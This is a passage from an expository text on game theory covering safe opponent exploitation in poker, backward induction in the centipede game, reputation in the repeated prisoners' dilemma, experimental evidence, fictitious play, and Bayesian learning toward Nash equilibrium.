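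Most of that came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain was about 0.04. Against an opponent who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play, perhaps because it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded. It also did 0.05 worse than equilibrium play against an equilibrium opponent. Caen and colleagues call this near-equilibrium safety, but an equilibrium opponent doesn't try to exploit anyone, so this result is weak evidence about the worst case. They give no guarantee and did not test opponents who change their strategy.

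The program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) limits its risk by checking each strategy after computing it. It starts with an equilibrium strategy and tracks how often the opponent takes each action in broadly similar situations. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the evidence shows that it differs from equilibrium play by more than ten percentage points, and it assumes the smallest difference that fits the evidence. It then computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before using one, it calculates exactly how much that response could lose to a perfect opponent, and discards it if the loss is over a fixed limit. If its model of the opponent is wrong, the program may miss winnings, but it can't exceed the limit.

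Li and Huang tested it in Leduc hold'em against 24 opponents, half with one or two glaring errors and half with small errors everywhere. With 800 hands against each and a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, it won 0.209 chips a hand by the end of the matches. A program that waited for proof that an exploit was making money won 0.034, and a perfect best response would have won 1.169. Playing a best response to the same model half the time and equilibrium the other half won slightly more, 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have taken 2.04 a hand from it, nearly 14 times the budget. For a given gain, mixing increased the risk much more here than in rock-paper-scissors, where the risk only doubled.

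### Too little data, changes and traps

An exploiter can avoid losses and still never find the weakness. Li and Huang's program found something to exploit in only 1 of the 12 Leduc opponents with small errors everywhere after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. Confirming that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10% takes around 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provided only tens of observations in each kind of situation. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, but in situations so rare that the program won nothing extra in 800 hands. With less cautious methods, too little data leads to losses instead, as it did for Johanson and Bowling's restricted responses.

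If the opponent changes, an old model can be worse than no model. Suppose the rock-lover has thrown 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors, and then switches to scissors every time. A player who always best-responds to the full count keeps throwing paper and loses 13 throws in a row before rock becomes the best response. If she had counted 1,000 throws in the same proportions, she would lose about 125. Limiting her exploitability to 0.1 would make her slower to switch, because her safer strategy still appears to win on average until she has seen 25 scissors in a row, but she would lose only 2.5 points on average over those throws.

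Li and Huang tested the opposite change, in which the opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before starting to make mistakes. Because the evidence still included those early hands, the program was slow to detect the mistakes and stayed with equilibrium play, so it missed potential winnings but did not lose chips.

An opponent may also make mistakes on purpose. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) treats this as a separate danger from an inaccurate model, because better data doesn't help if the model is accurate until the opponent decides to punish the player for using it. Li and Huang tested their program against an opponent who showed a large weakness until the program started exploiting it, and then played the best response to the program's strategy. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand over the match, compared with 1.25 for the same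 program without a budget. Against an opponent who played the best response on every hand, the version without a budget lost 1.79 chips a hand, while the version with one never had an expected loss of more than about 0.06 on any hand.

The budget applies to each hand, though, so a perfect opponent could in principle win up to 0.15 × 800 = 120 chips over a match. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would allow no expected loss at all. Under this rule, an opponent who fakes a weakness must first lose at least as much in expectation as he can later gain from the deception. In games where faking a weakness loses nothing against equilibrium play, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player following the rule never departs from equilibrium.

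## Games with several moves: when actions show what kind of player one faces

An opponent who fakes a weakness relies on his earlier moves being evidence about him. Moves are also evidence within a single game if the players take turns. A player then sees some of her opponent's moves before she chooses, and he knows she sees them. Backward induction, the usual method for solving such games, ignores this evidence, and game theorists have argued since the 1980s about whether that is a mistake.

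### Reasoning from the last move

In backward induction, a player works out what a payoff-maximising player would choose at the last move, takes that choice as given, and does the same for each earlier move, back to the first.

The standard example is the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal devised. The version below shortens one in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022). Ann and Bob take turns choosing either to take, which ends the game, or to pass.

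| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody takes | 5 | 3 |

At move 4 Bob gets 4 by taking and 3 by passing, so he would take. Ann would then get 2 by passing at move 3, so she would take and get 3. Bob would then get 1 by passing at move 2, so he would take and get 2. Ann would therefore get 0 by passing at move 1, so she takes at once. She ends up with 1 and Bob with 0, although both would do better if the game reached move 3.

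Game theorists use backward induction because a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the split. Both get nothing if it is rejected. If the second player plans to reject any offer below 60, the first player's best response is to offer 60, and this is a Nash equilibrium. But a second player who has been offered 10 gets 10 by accepting and 0 by rejecting. Under backward induction, the first player therefore keeps 99 or 100. The tutorial notes that people in experiments often don't behave this way, so a first player who relies on backward induction in this game may get nothing.

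### Aumann's proof

As with the elimination of dominated actions, each step back from the end needs one more assumption about what the players believe. By move 1, Ann must know that Bob knows that she knows he is rational.

Suppose Ann passes at move 1 anyway. Backward induction predicts that Bob will take at move 2, because he expects her to take at move 3. But the same reasoning led him to expect her to take at move 1, and she didn't. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out that he could now doubt that she is rational, that she thinks he is, or some further assumption in this chain, and any of these doubts may stop him from taking. Ann's reason for taking at move 1 was her prediction that he would take at move 2, so his possible doubts matter to her before she moves.

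Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, nevertheless proved that if rationality is common knowledge, the players reach the backward-induction outcome. In his model, each player has a complete plan, which covers even moves the game never reaches, and knows her own plan. A player is rational if, at each of her moves, reached or not, there is no other plan that she knows would earn her more from there on.

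The proof also starts from the last move. Bob is rational, so he plans to take at move 4. Ann knows this because rationality is common knowledge, so she plans to take at move 3, which would earn her 3, rather than pass, which would earn her 2. Bob knows this too, so he plans to take at move 2. Ann knows that, so she takes at move 1. The same proof works for any finite game in which the players see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two endings.

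### What Bob would think after a surprise

In Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*,

Binmore, who had already questioned backward induction in 1987, criticizes Aumann's theorem. He argues that a rational player refrains from deviating because of what she expects would happen if she did. Her deviation would be irrational by the theory's own standard, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that when planning their replies. Aumann insists that his theorem doesn't cover what players would do after a deviation. Binmore replies that, if so, the theorem can't show that it is rational not to deviate.

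He illustrates this with a three-move centipede, and the same thing happens with the payoffs above. If Bob would pass at move 2 with probability one-third, Ann expects 1/3 × 3 = 1 from passing and then taking at move 3, the same as she gets by taking at once. In one Nash equilibrium, Bob has this plan and Ann takes at once, but passing would be just as rational for her. If she thinks he is more than one-third likely to pass, she should pass.

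Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, uses an example to argue that rationality cannot remain common belief throughout every possible course of play. If this common belief can break down, a player may rationally depart from backward induction, even if everyone believed in everyone's rationality at the start. According to Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Reny proved that this problem arises in all but a rare class of games.

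Stalnaker built a model in which rationality is common knowledge and the players still don't follow backward induction. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* traces Stalnaker's disagreement with Aumann to the meaning of one conditional, "if the game reached this move, the player would choose rationally there". Aumann judges Ann's plan for move 3 by what she knows in the actual situation, including that Bob would take at move 4. Stalnaker asks what she would believe in the nearest situation in which the game had reached move 3. For that to happen, Bob would have had to pass at move 2, which might have changed her mind about him. Stalnaker's *Belief revision in games* (1998) concludes that whether a choice is rational depends on how players would revise their beliefs after a surprise, as well as on what they believe now.

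Aumann thinks the objection is unsound, but *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) also shows that the argument for taking at the first move of the centipede doesn't need the disputed assumption. It is enough for the players to have common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. Suppose the last move they could reach under this assumption is move 3. Bob then knows at move 2 that Ann will take at move 3, so he would do better by taking at move 2, and the game would never get to move 3. The same argument shows that no other move after the first can be the last one reached.

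This proof depends on treating knowledge as something that can't turn out to be false. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, assumes only that the players start out certain of each other's rationality, in the sense of giving it probability 1. A player who is certain in this sense can still be surprised. In a game like the one above, Ben-Porath lists three explanations that Bob might consider when Ann passes:

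- Ann is irrational and chooses at random. Bob should pass, because he expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 from passing and gets 2 by taking.
- Ann is rational but thinks that Bob chooses at random. She would then pass again at move 3, so Bob should pass and take 4.
- Ann is rational and thinks that Bob is too, but she expects him to conclude that she chooses at random. She will take at move 3, so Bob should take now.

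The assumption of rationality doesn't determine which of these Bob should believe. Suppose Ann expects him to believe the first. She passes, he passes, and she takes 3 at move 3. Both were rational throughout, and at the start each was certain that the other was rational. Ben-Porath proves that the game can end this way, or with either player taking at their first chance, but not with Bob taking at move 4 or with nobody taking.

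He also proves that backward induction is right if the players are certain that everyone has a small chance of slipping at each move. Bob can then explain Ann's pass as a slip and still believe that she is rational. Dekel and Gul find a similar idea in Aumann's model, where past deviations are irrelevant to what a player will do next.

Bob may also reach the backward-induction answer if, like the players studied by Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), he keeps believing that his opponent is rational for as long as her moves allow it. He could then suppose that Ann passed because she wrongly expected him to pass, and that she plans to take at move 3. He would take at move 2, and if she expected this, she would take at move 1. So backward induction is a good guide if Bob treats a surprising pass as a slip or as part of a plan to take later, but a poor one if he treats it as a sign that Ann tends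 to pass. With these payoffs, he should pass if he thinks the chance that she will pass again is more than one-third.

### Imitating the kind of player who passes

Before either of them moves, Ann may doubt that Bob will maximise his payoff. Suppose she can take 2 or pass to him. If he then takes, she gets 0, and if he passes, she gets 6. A payoff-maximising Bob would take. But if she thinks there is a probability p that he is someone who always passes, she expects 6p from passing, so she should pass if p is more than 1/3.

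Now suppose that Bob has an earlier move, at which he can take 2 for himself or pass to Ann.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bob takes at the start | 0 | 2 |
| Ann takes | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at the end | 0 | 7 |
| Nobody takes | 6 | 5 |

Under backward induction, Bob takes 2 at the start. If he passes instead, Ann cannot safely conclude that he always passes, because a payoff-maximising Bob has a reason to imitate a player who does. If she drew that conclusion, she would pass too, and he could get 7 by passing at the start and taking at the end.

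If p is 40%, a rational opponent always imitates the type who always passes. Ann therefore learns nothing from his pass and still thinks there is a 40% chance that he will pass again. She expects 2.4 from passing, so she passes, and she gets nothing the 60% of the time that he doesn't pass again.

If p is 10%, a payoff-maximising Bob can't imitate the Bob who always passes every time, because Ann would still put the chance that he is that Bob at 10% and would take, leaving him with 1. In equilibrium, a payoff-maximising Bob passes at the start two times in nine. Ann then sees a pass 30% of the time, and a third of those passes come from the Bob who always passes. At that probability, she is indifferent between taking and passing. She passes one time in six, which gives a payoff-maximising Bob who passes an average of 1/6 × 7 + 5/6 × 1 = 2, the same as he gets by taking at the start.

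His pass is therefore evidence but not proof, since it raises her probability from 10% to 33%. If she treated it as proof and always passed, a payoff-maximising Bob would always imitate, and she would earn an average of 0.6 instead of the 2 she could have had.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Imitation can change the outcome of a much longer game. If two players know that they will play the prisoners' dilemma exactly N times, backward induction implies that they will defect in every round. Both will defect in the last round whatever has happened before, so cooperating in the second-to-last round can't earn a reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But in experiments people usually cooperate for a while.

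Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain this by supposing that Column sees a small probability δ that Row can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. If Row is not restricted in this way, she maximises her total payoff. The argument is easiest to follow with 1 subtracted from each payoff used earlier, so that mutual cooperation gives 1 each, mutual defection gives 0, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

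1. If Row defects after Column has cooperated, she reveals that she isn't a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both players get 0 from every later round.
2. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect forever. With n rounds left, this earns him n against tit-for-tat and loses him at most 1 otherwise. If he gives tit-for-tat a probability of q, he can therefore expect at least qn − 1. If he defected in the previous round, Row will defect in this one, and his minimum is q(n − 1) − 2.
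3. Row can play tit-for-tat herself. Her total will then be within 3 of Column's, so she can expect at least q(n − 1) − 5.
4. If Row defects on a cooperating Column, she gets at most 2 now and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she gets at least −1 now and at least q(n − 2) − 5 afterwards. Cooperating is better if n is more than 8/q + 2.

Until that point, a payoff-maximising Row behaves like a tit-for-tat player, so Column learns nothing about her and q stays at δ. If δ is 10%, she plays tit-for-tat until at most 82 rounds are left, or for at least the first 918 rounds of a 1,000-round game. Column may still defect sometimes, but defecting lowers his payoff, and Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has a limit that doesn't depend on N. If one also excludes equilibria that could be improved for one player without hurting the other, nobody defects before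 the last 83 rounds.

These limits are loose. For example, when Column is sure that Row plays tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should happen only in the last one.

Cooperation can arise even if Column knows that Row maximises her payoff, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he gains from it too. Kreps and colleagues show that the same holds with further layers of doubt, provided it never becomes common knowledge that Row is not a tit-for-tat player.

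However, the kind of doubt matters. If Column thinks instead that Row may simply enjoy mutual cooperation, and Row has no such doubt about Column, both defect throughout. If each has this doubt about the other, cooperating until near the end and defecting throughout are both equilibria. The tit-for-tat case is the only one in which Kreps and colleagues prove that cooperation must happen.

Step 2 is useful advice even for a player who doesn't expect an equilibrium. Suppose the other player either uses tit-for-tat or always defects. Compared with always defecting, cooperating until she defects lowers Column's payoff by 1 against the defector and raises it by N − 2 against tit-for-tat. It gives him a higher expected payoff if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1/(N − 1), which is about 11% for 10 rounds and 1% for 100. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's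 Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

### How people play the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey reported the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). The first player took at the first move in only 37 of 662 games. The table shows the dollar payoffs in their basic four-move game and how often players took at each move once they had reached it.

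| Move | First player gets | Second player gets | Took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first player) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 7% |
| 2 (second player) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 3 (first player) | 1.60 | 0.40 | 65% |
| 4 (second player) | 0.80 | 3.20 | 75% |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 | |

Against opponents like these, a first player who passed once and then took would earn 0.38 × 0.20 + 0.62 × 1.60, or about $1.07 on average, instead of the $0.40 from taking immediately, as backward induction recommends. Passing both times would earn about $1.44, because a quarter of the second players who reached the last move passed up $3.20 and left the first player with $6.40. McKelvey and Palfrey explain the results with a model in which about 5% of players are altruists who always pass, others imitate them early on, and everyone makes some errors.

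Chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead, so two teams of economists had them play the centipede game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij, in *Field Centipedes* (2009), found that 69% of the chess players who moved first ended the game immediately, and that every grandmaster did. In their laboratory sessions, only 3% of games between students ended at the first move, but this rose to 30% when students moved first against chess players. The students were presumably no better at backward induction in those games, so they seem to have expected chess players to act differently from other students.

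Levitt, List and Sadoff got nearly the opposite result in *Checkmate* (2011). Only about 4% of their chess players took at the first move, and none of the grandmasters did. The same people also played a game in which two players take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. Backward induction gives a winning strategy in this game against any kind of opponent. Many of the chess players found it, but those who did were not noticeably more likely to take early in the centipede game. Passing in the centipede game is therefore poor evidence that a player can't reason backwards, since the player may simply expect the other to pass.

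Nobody has fully explained why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. With the payoffs in the table, a first player does better by passing once and then taking than by taking at once, unless the second player would take at move 2 more than six times in seven. If second players took 69% of the time, as Palacios-Huerta and Volij's first movers did, she would average about $0.63 by passing, but against their grandmasters she should take the 40 cents at once.

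## Learning the opponent's strategy from repeated play

A player who meets the same opponent many times can learn from the opponent's past play as well as from averages of how other people behave. Under most learning rules, she starts with a guess and corrects it after each round. Whether her forecasts become accurate depends on which kinds of opponent her starting beliefs allow for, and on whether the opponent is also learning about her.

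### Counting past moves

In 1951 George Brown introduced fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to the proportions of her opponent's past moves. Moon's *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) lets her begin with a guess about those proportions, which counts as a number of imaginary rounds. Suppose her guess in rock-paper-scissors counts as four throws, two of them rock, one paper and one scissors. She starts with paper. If her opponent throws scissors, her count becomes two rocks, one paper and two scissors, so she expects 40% rock, 20% paper and 40% scissors, and her best response is rock. If the guess had counted as 400 throws in the same proportions, one throw of scissors would have barely changed her expectations.

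A player can learn a stationary opponent's strategy by counting his moves. If he is counting her moves too, his probabilities keep changing, but their average play may still converge to an equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it does in every two-player zero-sum game. Moon lists other cases, including games in which all players get the same payoff. The list also includes two-player games in which one player has only two actions, apart from some special cases involving ties.

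If a zero-sum game has many equilibria, the proportions may approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. Moon gives a game in which Row chooses between two actions, and any strategy that plays the first with probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is an equilibrium strategy. He proves that in games of this kind Row's proportions never settle, no matter how she breaks ties.

Convergence can also be very slow. A common measure of the remaining gap is the sum of the exploitabilities of the two players' average strategies. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that halving this gap takes at most about four times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproves this with a game in which it takes eight times as many. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that this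 factor can be arbitrarily large. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions in which halving the gap takes 2^k times as many rounds, so with 76 actions it takes 256 times as many.

The smallest example is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that both players choose only in the first round. After that, the two players always make the same throw as each other, in runs that are each one throw longer than the last. Each player's frequencies of rock, paper and scissors approach one third, but anyone watching could see that the throws are not random.

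### Shapley's counterexample

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that in some games even the averages don't converge. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games via the geometrical approach* (2024) uses a version of his game in which Row wants to choose the same number as Column, and Column wants to choose the number one ahead of Row's, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
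|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time and earn 1/3 a round on average.

Suppose both start with 1 and keep their last choice whenever two numbers are tied. Row does best by staying at 1, but Column moves to 2. Once Column has chosen 2 more often than 1, Row moves to 2 as well. Column then moves to 3, Row follows, Column moves to 1, Row follows, and the cycle starts again. The stages between moves get longer, because a longer record takes more rounds to outweigh. The first eight last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds, and later ones are each about 47% longer than the one before. The latest stages therefore always make up a large part of the record, and each number's share keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

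One player or the other wins in every round of the cycle, so their average payoffs swing between about 0.41 and 0.59, always above the 1/3 they would expect in equilibrium.

*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that the averages converge from certain starting points. If Row starts with 1 and Column with 3, and they treat ties as before, play cycles through the three cells where neither player wins. Each number's share approaches a third, as in equilibrium, but both players earn 0 in every round, as did the players who kept choosing the same action in Fudenberg and Levine's example.

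According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), later researchers found that play's approach to Shapley's cycle is surprisingly robust. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) cites two other games in which play fails to converge, a three-player game with two actions per player where it also approaches a cycle and a two-player game where it is chaotic.

### Bayesian learning and the grain of truth

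A player who noticed Shapley's cycle could easily predict it, but a player using fictitious play never notices it. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains why. Fictitious play is what a player does if she cares only about the current round and believes that her opponent ignores past play. She updates her beliefs correctly, but she has ruled out from the start that he might be reacting to her.

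A Bayesian learner can consider any strategies her opponent might be using. She starts with a probability for each, updates these probabilities after every round, and plays the strategy that is best for the whole game given her beliefs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the best-known result about such players in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. The result applies to games repeated forever, in which players see each other's actions, know their own payoffs and value later rounds less than earlier ones.

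The theorem needs two conditions. Every player must best-respond to her beliefs, and those beliefs must give positive probability to anything that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies. The second condition holds if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small. In *Limits to Rational Learning*, Levy (2015) restates the conclusion. For any small number ε, there comes a round after which the probabilities of everything that can happen in the rest of the game are within ε of their values in some ε-equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. This ε-equilibrium may differ from round to round.

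Kalai and Lehrer illustrate this with the repeated prisoners' dilemma. Ann thinks that Bob is using one of a list of trigger strategies, all of which defect forever once anyone has defected. She gives a probability of 0.5 to the strategy that otherwise always cooperates, and probabilities of 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on to the strategies that start defecting in round 1, 2, 3 and so on even if nobody has defected before.

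If Bob cooperates in the first three rounds, he can't be using any of the strategies that defect in round 1, 2 or 3. These had a total prior probability of 0.4375, which leaves 0.5625 for the rest. The probability that he will cooperate permanently is now 0.5/0.5625, or about 0.89. After ten rounds of cooperation, it is above 0.999.

Suppose Ann values each round at 90% of the one before, and the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Defecting at once would earn her at most 12, with 3 now and 9 from all later rounds. If she cooperates until Bob defects, she earns 20 if he is a permanent cooperator and at least 9 otherwise, so she expects at least 14.5 and should cooperate. If Bob has the same beliefs about her, both cooperate forever, as they could in an equilibrium. If he instead thinks she is likely to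 defect in round 4, he may defect first, in round 3. Ann will then be certain that he will defect forever and will do the same, which is another equilibrium. Their starting beliefs determine which equilibrium they reach.

### How the proof works

1. *Predictions become accurate.* Suppose Bob really is going to cooperate forever. Ann gave this a probability of 0.5, so the probability she gives to any number of cooperative rounds can't be below 0.5. That probability is the product of her forecasts for each round, which are 75%, 83%, 90%, 94% and so on. If she went on forecasting cooperation at 90% a round, the product would fall below 0.5 after seven rounds. Her forecasts must therefore approach 100%. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that something similar is true when the opponent randomises, and for forecasts of the entire future.
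2. *Players best-respond to nearly correct beliefs.* Each player's strategy is the best one given what she expects, and her expectations about what will actually happen are now nearly right. She may still be wrong about what would happen if she did something else.
3. *These mistakes don't affect the path of play.* Suppose Ann cooperates because she thinks Bob would punish her for defecting, when in fact he would forgive her. Kalai and Lehrer replace Bob's strategy with one that would punish her. Nothing changes in the rounds that are actually played, and Ann's cooperation is now a best response to his new strategy. The same replacement for every player produces an approximate equilibrium in which play looks almost the same. With more than two players this takes extra care, because they may disagree about what a third would do.

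The first step also shows that learning can take longer when the grain of truth is smaller. If Ann puts a probability of 0.5 on the truth, there can be at most six rounds in which she forecasts at 90% something that is certain to happen. If she puts one in a million on it, there can be up to 131 such rounds. The theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes, because it allows the grain to be any size above zero.

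### Prediction without a rational opponent

Only the second and third steps assume that everyone is rational. Ann's forecasts become accurate because of her beliefs and how she updates them, so it doesn't matter why Bob chose his strategy. Suppose he defects from round 3 onwards because he gets bored. Ann gave that strategy a probability of 0.0625, and after the third round she will predict him perfectly.

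Ann has a bigger problem if her beliefs exclude Bob's actual strategy. If Bob tosses a coin each round to choose his move, he will eventually defect and then cooperate. Ann gave this sequence a probability of zero, and probability theory doesn't tell her how to update after an event she thought impossible, so she needs to start with a longer list of possible strategies.

Play converges to equilibrium only if the other players best-respond too. If Bob always throws rock, Ann can learn to beat him, but their play will never be an equilibrium.

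Accurate forecasts don't guarantee Ann the payoff of a best response, because she learns only about situations that arise in play. If Bob would cooperate whatever she did, she might never find out. Some learning rules guarantee a payoff without predicting the opponent, but the guarantee is relative to a different benchmark.

The grain of truth is not strictly necessary either. Sandroni's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (1995) uses Rowena and Colin's game, in which both get 2 if both choose C, 1 if both choose D, and 0 if they choose differently. Suppose each thinks that the other chooses C with some fixed probability, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each then forecasts C with probability 1/2 in the first round. C is the better choice if its probability is above 1/3, so both choose it. Their forecasts then rise to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5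 and so on, and they choose C forever, which is an equilibrium.

But the forecasts for the first n rounds multiply to 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero. Each player therefore gives zero probability to the other choosing C forever, even though that is what happens. After 99 rounds, each is 99% sure that the other will choose C in the next round and 91% sure of C in all of the next ten, but still certain that the other will eventually choose D. Sandroni shows that Kalai and Lehrer's condition is necessary for accurate forecasts of the whole future, and that a weaker condition is enough for accurate forecasts any fixed number of rounds ahead. Players usually need only the second kind of accuracy, because they value later rounds less.

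### An opponent for every rule

Nachbar explains why even a cautious player can't give some probability to every strategy her opponent might use. For any rule that forecasts from past play whether an opponent will go left or right, there is an opponent who goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. The rule's forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. If the rule forecasts from past proportions, as in fictitious play, this opponent only has to alternate between left and right.

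Ann therefore has to leave some strategies out, and she might reasonably start with simple ones. In matching pennies, Ann wins if the coins match. Suppose she and Bob each think the other is either tossing a coin, always showing heads or always showing tails, with a probability of one-third each. Neither has a reason to prefer one side in the first round, so suppose both happen to show heads. Each now thinks the other has a 5/6 chance of showing heads again, so Ann shows heads and Bob shows tails. Ann has now seen Bob show both sides, so she is certain that he is tossing a coin, and heads seems as good to her as tails. If she keeps showing heads, she loses every round from the second onwards. After a hundred tails in a row she still thinks he is tossing a coin, because nothing else on her list allows for one head followed by tails.

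Neither player's best response is on the other's list, because each should watch the first throw and then respond to it, and none of the three listed strategies does that. Ann could add "watch, then respond" to her list, but her best response to the longer list would be even more complicated.

Nachbar proves that this problem is general. He gives each player a list of strategies and requires the lists to be neutral, which means roughly that they don't depend on the payoffs, treat the players and their actions alike, and include trivial variations of any strategy already on them, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. A list that includes a strategy that randomises must also include a deterministic one that always picks something the random one might have picked. In matching pennies, no neutral lists let each player both learn to predict any strategy on the opponent's list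 and have a best response on their own.

Suppose one of Ann's best responses is a deterministic strategy on the list. Bob's list then includes the strategy that always shows the opposite side from hers, because it is only a trivial variation of her strategy. If he used it, she would lose every round. She is supposed to be able to learn to predict him, so she would come to expect this, and tossing a coin would be better. Her strategy therefore can't have been a best response. Randomizing doesn't avoid the problem, because if a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might produce.

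The theorem also covers rock-paper-scissors and many other games, including any game in which neither player has a dominant action, if the players care little enough about the future. It doesn't cover the prisoners' dilemma, where defecting dominates, so it doesn't conflict with Kalai and Lehrer's example. Nachbar adds that learning need not fail in these games. He shows only that caution isn't enough to guarantee success, because the players' beliefs have to be partly coordinated before the game begins.

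### When nobody knows the other's payoffs

Nachbar's result depends on what counts as a neutral list. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) puts no such restrictions on beliefs or on how players learn, but it assumes that each player is unsure of the other's exact payoffs.

In their example, A and B play matching pennies for treats. B buys A an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

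Suppose the players care only about the current round and both have learned to predict well. If A is certain to show heads, B predicts this and shows tails. But A would then have predicted tails and shown tails too. No pair of definite choices lets both players predict each other correctly, so at least one of them must be randomising. A rational player randomises only if she expects the same payoff from heads and tails.

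A player is almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Suppose A values the ice cream at 1.1, the milkshake at 1 and losing at 0. She is indifferent only if she thinks B will show heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.1, or about 47.6%. Her forecast depends only on her starting beliefs and on what the players have done so far, so after any given number of rounds there are only finitely many forecasts she could have. If her tastes could be any numbers in some range, the probability that they exactly match one of these forecasts is zero. So she doesn't randomise, B doesn't either, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

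Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who care about the future. This case is harder because patient players can respond to each other in more complicated ways. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses every action, and add a small random amount to each payoff. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. If the random amounts are normally distributed, the same failure has a positive probability in any finite game.

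Average play can still look like an equilibrium to an outsider, as it does when both players use fictitious play in matching pennies. The theorem also assumes perfect rationality, so it doesn't apply to players who toss a coin whenever two actions seem nearly equally good, even though doing so would lower their payoffs very little.

### Close to an equilibrium, but not at one

Even when the grain of truth condition holds, Kalai and Lehrer prove only that play approaches approximate equilibria. They asked whether it must also approach exact equilibria, and Levy showed that it need not.

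His example has six players, who spend nearly all their time in an equilibrium that everybody likes. In rare rounds, four of them play a game in which each should choose left or right with equal probability if a fifth player, C, is certain to choose right. C always chooses right, but in the nth of these rounds the others believe he will choose left with probability d³, where d is a small number that shrinks as n grows. Given this belief and their payoffs, each of the four is indifferent when the other three choose left with probability 1/2 + d. If d is 0.1, for instance, an error of 0.001 in their beliefs raises the probability that each chooses left from 50% to 60%.

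Levy lets d shrink fast enough that the errors in belief have a finite sum, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But d shrinks slowly enough that someone who saw every round could tell with certainty that the players weren't in any exact equilibrium.

This hardly matters to the players, because each loses almost nothing by choosing left slightly too often. Kalai and Lehrer had already shown that over any fixed number of rounds, play comes close to an exact equilibrium. Levy points out that the payoffs in his game are very special, and leaves open whether the same thing can happen with two players or with typical payoffs.

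### Finding a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is useful in games such as matching pennies only if some broad class of strategies includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Such a class is hard to find because working out best responses can lead to an infinite regress. If Ann works out her best response by simulating Bob, and Bob works out his by simulating Ann, neither ever finishes.

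*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) avoids the regress with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can use it to check whether another program's probability of producing a given output is greater than p, even if the other program also uses the oracle. The oracle gives the answer when it is clearly yes or clearly no, but may answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

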